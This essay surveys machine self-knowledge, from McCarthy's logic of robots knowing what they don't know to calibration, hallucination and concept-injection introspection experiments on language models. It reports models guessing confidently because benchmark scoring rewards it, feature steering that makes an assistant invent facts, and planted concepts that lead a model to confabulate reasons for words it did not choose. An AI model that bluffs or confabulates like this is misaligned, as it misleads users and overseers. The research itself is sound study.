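In his review of Penrose, McCarthy wrote that the cases that matter most for AI don't need the complications Gödel had to introduce. The dog example is one such case. Suppose the robot also has thousands of beliefs about furniture, batteries and guests, none of which involves the garden door or the dog's location. If those beliefs are consistent, they have a model, and adding either column of the table to it gives a model of all the robot's beliefs. So if the other beliefs are consistent, they remain consistent when we add the four premises and either that the dog is outside or that it isn't. The robot can reach this conclusion without constructing a model of its other beliefs.

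The robot can't always prove outright that it doesn't know where the dog is. Every sentence follows from inconsistent beliefs, so a proof that some sentence doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs is also a proof that they are consistent. But Gödel had shown that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If the robot's beliefs form such a theory, it can't use them to prove that the dog's location doesn't follow from them. It can prove only that the location doesn't follow if its beliefs are consistent, and then assume that they are.

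The robot doesn't need this assumption for the four premises alone, since either column of the table shows that they are consistent. But even that argument relies on a theory about sentences and the ways they can be true. It isn't a deduction from the four premises, which are about a dog and a door. Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic (1985) instead describes the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who can also draw conclusions from not believing something. For example, he can conclude that he has no older brother because he doesn't believe he has one, and he would know if he did.

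### What the method costs

McCarthy had pointed out a more ordinary difficulty in 1977, which is that people undoubtedly have some contradictory beliefs, so no logical model satisfies all of them. For a robot with contradictory beliefs, the statement "if my beliefs are consistent, the question is open" is true but useless, because its beliefs are not consistent.

McCarthy therefore divided the process into two steps. The robot first chooses the sentences that seem relevant to the question, then looks for models of those sentences alone. He called the first step conjectural and suggested that a program might do it by searching for keywords, although he hoped for a less arbitrary method.

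A keyword search can easily go wrong. Suppose the robot searches its memory for "dog" and "door" and finds the four premises. The search misses "Rex is always in the garden at noon", and the robot also knows that Rex is the dog and that it is noon. The robot then constructs its two models and concludes that it can't work out where the dog is. The proof is correct for the four premises, but the conclusion about the robot is false because the other facts it knows imply that the dog is in the garden.

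One protection is to include more sentences, but this makes the second step harder. With n simple sentences there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, or about a billion for thirty sentences. A program doesn't have to try them all, since one suitable model on each side is enough. Existing programs can often find a model for thousands of simple sentences, but no known method is fast in every case. With quantifiers such as "for all", a model may have to contain infinitely many objects, and no program can always determine whether a model exists.

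Representing what a robot doesn't know about a telephone number also takes more than two models. If the robot knows only that Mike's number has seven digits and begins with 333, there are 10,000 possibilities. McCarthy proposed leaving the value as a parameter, so that a single description covers a family of models, one for each possible number. If the robot then learns that the last digit is even, it still doesn't know the number, but only 5,000 possibilities remain.

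New premises can also overturn conclusions about ignorance. A sentence that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but a new premise can settle a question that was open before. The robot would therefore have to recheck what it doesn't know whenever it learns something relevant. The check is quick if the new sentence is true in both of the old models. If it is false in one of them, the robot has to look for another model to replace it, and if there is none, the robot has learned the answer.

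### How language models estimate what they know

A language model can't apply this method to what it learned in training, because its weights are not a list of premises. It can estimate how likely it is to be right. Such estimates are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that among the answers it gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent are correct:

`P(correct | confidence = c) = c`

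Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates do not help in deciding which questions to look up.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an influential early study from Anthropic, found that the company's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This prediction is the nearest counterpart to McCarthy's `know(robot, Telephone(Mike))`. It worked well on the kinds of question used in training but was less well calibrated on new kinds. The predicted probability of knowing the answer also rose,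 as it should, when the researchers added a document containing relevant information.

Training a model to be an assistant can damage its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam closely before this training, but much less closely afterwards.

Other researchers have looked for the source of such estimates inside the network. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, separated the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into features, each of which responds to a limited kind of input. Some features responded to the names of athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others to names that it couldn't. By strengthening a feature for unknown names, the researchers could make the assistant decline questions about people it knew. By strengthening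 one for known names, they could make it invent facts about people it had never come across.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the assistant to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The assistant therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom the researchers made up. When they altered the features involved, it answered that Batkin plays chess. Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this mechanism may be only part of what happens.

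The mechanism may also explain how some confident mistakes arise. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They think his familiar name suppressed the features for declining, although the model didn't know which papers he had written. McCarthy's notation distinguishes familiarity with a person from knowledge of a particular fact about them. A program may have the concept `Mike` and many facts about Mike without `know(robot, Telephone(Mike))` being true. A feature that responds only to the name doesn't distinguish these cases.

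### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors of this kind are to be expected from training on text. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

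That doesn't explain why assistants still guess after further training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1 percent chance of being right then does better on average by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

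`p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)`

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. If t is 0.75, for example, the model loses three points for a wrong answer.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that shows how much the scoring matters:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 |
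|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

By the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better. But it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, and its users would seldom have had a warning to look something up.

A test that penalizes wrong answers can also show how little a model's knowledge is worth when the model does not recognize what it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Only three of the models in the original study scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best scored 4.8.

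*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on a separate problem, questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training models to reason at length made them worse at it by 24 percent on average. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiments covered newer models, and the best of these stated probabilities that largely agreed with their decisions. This is encouraging, because calibrating a model's estimates wouldn't improve its decisions if it ignored them. But the agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right. A model could consistently give a disease a 90 percent chance, and act accordingly, when the true chance is 60 percent.

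### A proof and an estimate

The robot's two models and a language model's 30 percent confidence are different kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. The robot's proof can't be wrong about what follows from its premises, but it doesn't show that they are true or that the right ones were selected. If the door sensor is broken, the robot may correctly prove what follows from a false belief. If someone objects that the robot has left out what Rex does at noon, it can add that sentence and repeat the proof. We can't correct a single estimate of 30 percent this way. To find out whether to trust it, we have to collect many such estimates and see how often the answers were right, and the result may not hold for a new kind of question.

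Estimates have the advantage of covering everything the model has learned, without anyone having to list it. They also work when the evidence favors one answer without settling the question. McCarthy's method classifies "Is the President sitting?" as unsettled, whereas a calibrated model might give a 60 percent chance that he is, which would be useful to someone who had to bet.

A language model could use both kinds of evidence when the premises are in its prompt. If a user gives it the four sentences about the dog, it can write out models A and B, and a short program can check that each makes all four true. This would prove that the four sentences don't settle the question. The language model would still have to guess which sentences are relevant, as McCarthy's robot does, and translate them correctly into logic. It would probably judge relevance better than a keyword search.

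McCarthy's question about the safe was whether more thinking would help, and a confidence estimate alone doesn't answer it. A language model may have 30 percent confidence in both its first answer to a long multiplication and its guess at a stranger's birthday. Working through the multiplication step by step may raise the first figure to nearly 100 percent, but reasoning can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. To choose between thinking and searching, the model also needs an estimate of how much its confidence would rise with more thinking.

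## Programs built to reason about themselves, and the charge of wishful naming

McCarthy listed many things that a robot should observe about its own mind, but wrote that "Programs with much introspective consciousness do not yet exist." Researchers who shared his approach later built small programs that make some of these observations and contain symbols for knowing, saying, being able and "I". Drew McDermott, who had worked in the logicist tradition himself, had warned in 1976 that such names for symbols are easy to give and prove nothing about what a program does.

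### Requirements for explicit self-awareness

Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, proposed changes and additions to McCarthy's design. He wanted agents to have what he called explicit self-awareness. Such an agent stores its self-knowledge in a form people can examine, can display that knowledge, preferably in ordinary language, and reasons about itself by the same methods it uses for everything else. An operating system that monitors itself for errors doesn't qualify, because it has no model of itself that it can reason with.

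Several of Schubert's requirements concern what the agent can express. First-order logic has "all" and "some", but no direct way to write "Most of my programs are probably bug-free." Schubert wanted a logic about as expressive as English, so that the agent could easily explain itself to people. He also wanted terms for ordinary events, because McCarthy's situations are states of the whole universe, which makes them awkward for describing a car accident, or two years without funding that delayed a robot's first trials.

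Schubert also defined not knowing. He counted an agent as knowing only what a retrieval procedure of limited power returns, so if the procedure returns no, the agent doesn't know. When asked whether 76543 is prime, his imagined robot says that it doesn't immediately know, thinks for a while, and then says that now it does. The definition makes ignorance easy to establish, but it doesn't help with McCarthy's example of the safe, where the robot has to decide whether more thinking is worthwhile.

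Another example is a robot whose owner comes home and asks whether anyone telephoned. A program could answer "no" whenever it finds no record of a call, but Schubert thought this risky because the robot may have been out of earshot. He wanted it to reason from sentences about its own powers of observation: if I am awake and near a ringing phone, I hear it; I remember such things for at least several days; I was awake and near the phone all afternoon; I remember no call. It follows that nobody called. McCarthy's robot reasons the same way about its battery when it knows that it would be aware of low power. If the answer is wrong, one of the premises must be false, and someone can look for it.

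The hardest requirement is summarizing. A person who hears a long account of grants, failed tests and departing students can say that the project was a struggle with many setbacks. Schubert was puzzled by how people do this, and thought no system could be fully self-aware in the human sense unless it could summarize its own past in this way. He also wanted the agent to have a "life plan" that it would continually revise and partly carry out.

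He had in mind EPILOG, a reasoning program that he and others had been developing for years. His colleague Aaron Kaplan used it for a short demonstration. The user types questions in logical notation, and EPILOG answers mostly in the same notation. When the user asks what it is doing, it answers that it is conversing with the user. It denies being human, and when the user asks whether it believes that it isn't human, it says yes. It deduces these answers rather than reading them from a script. Its knowledge that a conversation is under way, for instance, starts from a sentence it generates when a session opens.

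EPILOG also outputs the false statement that it can help to solve transportation problems. Schubert explains that the demonstration included this sentence to show that the system could use information about its abilities. He also calls the system "utterly bland and lifeless", because it only reacts to questions and never shows initiative.

### The silenced robots

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, uses a test from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each swallow one of five pills. Two of the pills make whoever swallows them unable to speak, and the other three are harmless. One robot, R3, gets a harmless pill, and the other two get the silencing pills. A person then asks which pill each robot received and accepts an answer only with a proof.

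The researchers ran the test in a simulated world and on three small humanoid robots called Naos. On the Naos, a tap on a sensor in the head took the place of the pill. The researchers had muted two of the robots without giving them this information. The question prompts each robot to try to prove that it knows, at time t4, that it did not take a silencing pill at time t2:

`K(R3, t4, ¬happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2))`

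K stands for "knows". Every robot fails at its first attempt at the proof and tries to say "I don't know", but only R3 makes a sound. It hears itself, adds this fact to its knowledge and tries the proof again. Then it says, "Sorry, I know now!"

The researchers supplied these premises in advance:

- It is common knowledge that a robot that takes a silencing pill says nothing afterwards.
- R3 knows that it received either a silencing pill or a placebo, and not both.
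- R3 knows the order of the five moments in the test.
- If a robot knows "if p then q" and knows p, it knows q.
- If a robot knows "if p then not q" and knows q, it knows that p is false.

The sentence that R3 adds after speaking is

`K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))`

Here S means "says", and the asterisk marks the first person. The proof then takes three steps:

1. From the common knowledge about pills and the order of the moments, R3 knows that if it took a silencing pill at t2, it does not say "I don't know" at t4.
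2. R3 knows that it did say "I don't know" at t4.
3. By the last premise, R3 knows that it did not take a silencing pill at t2.

Since the pill was one kind or the other, it must have been a placebo.

This proof doesn't depend on what R3 said, because the premise about pills covers every possible remark. R3 therefore reasons from the fact that it made a noise, whereas people in some related puzzles reason from their own ignorance.

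The silenced robots can't work out what happened to them. They would need a further premise, that a robot with a placebo hears itself when it tries to speak, and a way to notice that they had heard nothing. Schubert wanted the same kind of reasoning for the telephone calls. The demonstration is also a poor test of whether the robots avoid mistakes, because if a muted robot had mistaken R3's voice for its own and "proved" that it could speak, nobody would have heard it say so.

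In the simulation, R3 didn't have to recognize its own voice. When its first proof failed, the program displayed "I don't know" on the screen and gave R3 the sentence about having spoken. Bringsjord and colleagues say this sentence stands in for a complex perceptual process they did not model. A person also had to type the question again to start the second proof. The Nao robots relied on hearing instead of a supplied sentence. An experimenter could test how well this works by playing a recording of R3's voice to a muted robot.

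The paper's title suggests more than its lead researcher, Selmer Bringsjord, believes. He holds that real self-consciousness requires felt experience, which no mere machine can have. He calls the robots "zombies" and claims only to have reproduced part of the logical structure of self-consciousness, in a form that lets a machine pass a definite test. The result supports that narrower claim, because a general theorem prover, given a sentence about the robot's own action, reached a conclusion about the robot that it couldn't reach before.

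### McDermott's two complaints

Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a review named after McDermott's 1976 paper, describes three mistakes that McDermott ridiculed in the paper and admitted making himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that expresses what a programmer would like part of a program to do rather than what it does. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's advice, by way of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, that someone who has called the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

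*Truly Part of You*, on the Read the Sequences site, gives another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second symbol, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The program works exactly as before. Readers had used the English words to fill in what they know about happiness, but the program could use none of that knowledge.

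The paper also criticizes the habit of describing what is wrong with the first version of a program as if that amounted to having written the second. Ireson-Paine adds that this can discourage others from doing the work. This is a danger in work on robot self-awareness, where the lists of requirements are much longer than the programs, though McCarthy and Schubert were at least frank about the difference between the two.

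McDermott's later criticism went beyond the logicists' vocabulary to their method. He attacked their position in *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987), though Reichgelt's (1987) review of the paper lists him among the logicists, alongside McCarthy and Hayes. McDermott looked back at Hayes's 1978 proposal that researchers write down common-sense knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic and postpone the question of what programs would do with it.

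This makes sense if thinking is mostly deduction, since what follows from a set of sentences doesn't depend on the program that uses them. But someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that somebody drank the soda hasn't deduced it, because the soda might have spilled. And people don't usually prove that their plans will work. If much of thought is like this, the sentences alone don't determine what a program should conclude, and researchers can't judge the sentences without also studying how programs will use them. McDermott saw this as one reason the effort had stalled.

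Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough and compared him to a child who has good reasons to stop believing in Santa Claus but doesn't want to.

McCarthy responded in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He conceded that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was still essential to it. In his view, planning includes something very like a proof that the plan will work within a simplified model of the situation, although choosing the model takes other kinds of reasoning. He also admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know independently of how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism.

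In the notes, McCarthy is more confident about a puzzle that McDermott and Steve Hanks had found in nonmonotonic reasoning. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. We expect Fred to die, but the formal systems of the time, which assume as few unexpected changes as possible, also allowed an outcome in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. McCarthy reported that his group had already produced two new formalisms that avoid this by giving priority to earlier events. But solving one puzzle in a few months is little evidence of how many more there are, and McCarthy allowed that McDermott might find one that took years.

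McCarthy ended with a challenge, saying that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who tried to express general common-sense knowledge in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models now express a great deal of this knowledge in plain English, though nobody built most of logic into them by hand. He seems to have lost the bet, unless training has produced something equivalent to logic inside the networks.

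### Renaming the robot's symbols

The notes allow ordinary words as reminders of what a symbol is for, so long as nobody relies on their other connotations without adding axioms to support them. This suggests the logicist's best reply to the 1976 paper: the inferences and actions a symbol takes part in justify its name. In the advice taker, `want` would keep its meaning if it were renamed, because a premise leads from what is wanted to what the program does. EPILOG's claim to be "able" to solve transportation problems would not, because the symbol helps to answer questions about abilities but isn't connected to any ability.

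The silenced-robots proof, like any formal proof, stays valid if we replace every symbol in it with a meaningless one. The table shows which of the symbols' names are justified.

| Symbol | What it does in the experiment | A name it has earned |
|---|---|---|
| ingestDumbPill | Implies that the robot will not speak afterwards | "Something has silenced it" |
| S | On the Naos, enters memory when R3 hears its voice; in the simulation, the program supplies it | "Said" on the Naos; "displayed a message" in the simulation |
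| K | Obeys two rules of inference; a successful proof leads to an announcement | "Accepts", since no step requires what is known to be true |
| I | Refers to the robot that spoke | "R3" |

The last row matters most for a test of self-consciousness. The proof would be easier if we wrote "R3" in place of "I" throughout, because the sentence about speaking uses "I", the question uses "R3", and none of the listed premises connects the two. Bringsjord and colleagues had a good reason to distinguish "I" from "R3" in their logic, since a person can believe something about himself without believing it under any particular name. But they don't use that distinction in this experiment.

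Cogito, an earlier program from the same laboratory, takes the mirror test, in which an animal or robot has to notice a mark on its own head by looking in a mirror. Cogito waves left and then right, and sees another agent do the same at the same moments. One of its axioms says that an agent who copies it twice in this way is its reflection. It sees a red splotch on that agent, concludes that it has one too, and wipes its forehead to get rid of it. A good mimic would still fool Cogito, and its builders supplied the axiom about reflections, but it uses "I" in a way that R3 doesn't, to get from a fact about "that agent" to a fact about itself and then act on its own body.

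Some critics would reject the reply no matter how much a symbol does. Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, reports that Yorick Wilks thought McDermott and other logic-based researchers were mistaken to suppose that networks of inferential relations might be enough. This objection applies only partly to the Naos, because their symbol for speaking depends on sound as well as on other symbols. Searle's objection still applies to them, since he denied that running any program could make a state be about something.

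### Labels for features in neural networks

Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026), an entry in an online glossary, reports that Mitchell has revived McDermott's phrase to criticize how people talk about the reasoning that language models write out and about their internal representations. A programmer writes UNDERSTAND before the program works, but a researcher labels a feature inside a network only after finding it as a pattern of activation. The label plays no part in the network's computation, so in effect every feature already has a name like G0034.

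The charge can therefore apply to a researcher's description of the network, though not to the network itself. "Truth" was a wishful name for whatever the early probes detected, since they failed on sentences containing "not". The label is better supported for the unfamiliar-name features in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because altering them affected the assistant's answers as one would expect from the label. Calling them features for "knowing the answer" would have been wishful, since readers would wrongly have expected the assistant to decline the question about Karpathy's paper.

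Researchers could also apply McDermott's test to such labels by turning it into an experiment. They could give one group of people a feature's label, and another group only the feature's number, the inputs that activate it, and the effects of strengthening it. Both groups would then predict what the feature does in new cases. If the first group makes confident mistakes that the second avoids, the label is misleading.

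## Introspection in language models

A programmer can trace the inferences behind a logicist program's statement about itself and see what the statement is based on, but she can't do this with a language model. The model has learned from many texts in which people describe their own minds, so it can produce "I believe" and "I was thinking of" in the right contexts without using any information about its own state.

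Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The reply listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They conclude that the description was most likely role play, an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

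### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Their positive example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Whoever runs the model can change the temperature for each conversation, so the model can't have learned its value in training. At a low setting, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated that its temperature was "relatively low" because its recent replies had been consistent and unsurprising. At a high setting, the same question produced an ungrammatical reply and no accurate report. A model that always answered "low" would be right half the time, so the answer is introspective only if it would have been different at another setting. Comșa and Shanahan still count the report as introspective if the model infers the temperature from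 its own text, as a person might infer from his shaking hands that he is nervous.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think Comșa and Shanahan's sense of introspection is too weak, because anyone else who reads a model's text can make the same inference as the model. They require privileged access, meaning a model must report on itself better than another model could from the same prompt and text. They tested this by asking four models to judge the sampling temperature used to generate sentences that they or other models had written. The models could appear to introspect in Comșa and Shanahan's sense, but they did not meet the stricter standard.

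Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from text it has already produced, which excludes the temperature example. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it describes it. Suppose a researcher stimulates the network so that it tends to output the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would without the stimulation, and the next word is "love". This answer is accurate, and the state caused it, but it fails the last condition because the model did not represent itself as thinking about love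 before it produced the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023) define introspection more liberally in *What forms could introspective systems take?* They count any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. A system may even do this by applying to itself the theory it uses to understand others. A scientist who learns about her own mind from brain scans does not count as introspecting, because with present technology the results usually can't guide what she does at that moment.

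McCarthy's definition is weaker than all of these because it requires only beliefs about one's own mental state, whether or not they are true and however one got them. His definition could cover the temperature example, if we treat the setting as part of the model's mental state, and a model that learned about its own workings from a paper. The elephant poem is more doubtful, because an observer would first have to ascribe to the model the belief that it had read the poem aloud, and that belief would explain only the sentence that reports it.

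As a designer, McCarthy wanted a machine's beliefs about its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state, though his definition requires neither. A robot gains nothing from a wrong belief about its battery. Privileged access didn't matter to him in practice, because a robot that reads its own voltmeter can return to its charger in time even if its owner can read the meter equally well.

### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

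In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing two models. They trained the first to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of an answer. They trained the second on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so it seemed to be using information that its behaviour alone did not provide.

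Another explanation for the prediction results is similarity. An identical twin might predict your lunch order better than your doctor could, by asking himself what he would like. In Lindsey's account, Song and colleagues argue that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but doesn't think these results show that it is aware of its own processing. McCarthy had already noted that a program could simulate its own reaction to an input, which would let it predict itself without such awareness.

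In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song's group also tested models without any special training, using 21 openly available models and subjects that included grammar. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can ask it which of two sentences is grammatical and compare its answer with the probabilities it assigns them. The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The results are compatible if models have to learn to predict themselves, as Binder's first model did.

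Betley and colleagues (2025) studied tendencies instead of single answers. As Lindsey describes the experiment, they trained models to make risky decisions and then asked them to describe their attitude to choices between lotteries. The models answered that they were risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give randomly chosen weights to the features of each option. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

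McCarthy's robot could learn that it takes risks by reading its journal, but a language model has no journal of its training, so its description of itself must come from whatever the training changed. That change may be very simple. Wang and colleagues obtained the same kind of self-description when training could adjust only one pattern added to the network's activations. Perhaps a single push towards risk makes the model choose the riskier lottery and makes it more likely to output the word "risk". The description would then be true and would depend on the state it describes, but the model would not have observed how it makes decisions. Researchers could test this by training a model to take risks with money and avoid them in medicine, then checking whether it describes this difference.

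### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether a model notices a state that the researcher has put there. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each with its own activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for bread. He could then add it to the activations h at some layer, with a strength α, while the model was doing something else:

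`h′ = h + α · (a_bread − a_average)`

Lindsey told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models he tested claimed a detection in 100 trials.

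In many failed trials, the model's reply showed the influence of the planted concept even though the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" planted, the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even when the model succeeds, the experiment verifies only that it detected a concept and named it correctly. The model may have made up the rest of its reply, such as a remark that the thought "feels" out of place.

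Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the model's reports of detecting planted concepts. The first was that planting a concept makes the model answer "yes" to any question, but it did not do so for unrelated questions whose answer was no. The second was that the model reports a detection only because this lets it mention the planted concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore used a prompt that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

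Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to McCarthy's idea of observing an intention. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its activations before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Planting a concept this way can therefore give a model a false memory of an intention. Planting it after the reply had no similar effect, so the model was using its earlier activations, and not just the text, to judge whether it had meant the word.

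*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative result for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A planted concept made the model more inclined to answer "yes" when asked whether it had detected a thought, but it had the same effect when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all the settings tested. Without the second question, the model would have appeared to detect planted concepts with up to 97 percent accuracy.

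Hahami and colleagues then used a test that a model can't pass just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept in later layers.

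Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest openly available models, using 821 concepts and stranger control questions. At one setting, a planted concept led Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to claim 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the model reported a planted thought in another model as often as in itself. At other layers, it reported its own planted thoughts more often than it agreed to any of the control claims, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on those layers.

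The table gives the main results. Ranges show how the rates vary with the layer where researchers planted the concept.

| Study | Model | Detected a planted concept | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not counted separately | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | None in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | None in 50 |
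| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | No better than the control question | Not tested | Not comparable |

Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of these guesses were "apple". A model with a vague idea of the planted concept should make related mistakes, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what. When models do name the right concept, this may be only because planting it made the word more likely. In a further test, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word, which improved naming much more than detection.

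McCarthy knew of a similar form of introspection in the operating systems of the 1970s, which added up their own code every few minutes. A changed total showed that something had altered the code, but not what. This check is useful when a computer might be faulty, but it doesn't enable a program to report its beliefs.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects planted concepts. Some features support the answer "no" by default. A planted concept activates other features at earlier layers, and these suppress the default. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline questions.

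Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to tell whether a thought was present appeared when the model learned from pairs of replies, one better than the other, and that training on examples of good replies did not help.

Assistants also learn to deny having thoughts, which affects the results. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activation behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The original model therefore avoided false alarms partly because it tended not to answer "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) raised the detection rate of a smaller version of Qwen from 0.3 to 39.9 percent by changing only the instructions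 and background information. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a model's tendency to deny detecting anything more than a limit on what it can detect.

### A workspace of words

In all these experiments, researchers disturb a network and test whether the model detects the change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked instead for the part of a model's normal activity that it can report. Their question comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

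Their method measures how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, which determine the next word. They average this effect over all later positions in a text and over a thousand texts:

`J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)`

Applying J to a model's activations at a given moment gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to output, now or later, if an occasion arises. Only about 25 words are strongly active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

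This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They also split a fuller representation of each concept into the parts inside and outside the workspace. Replacing the inside part put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent for the much larger outside part.

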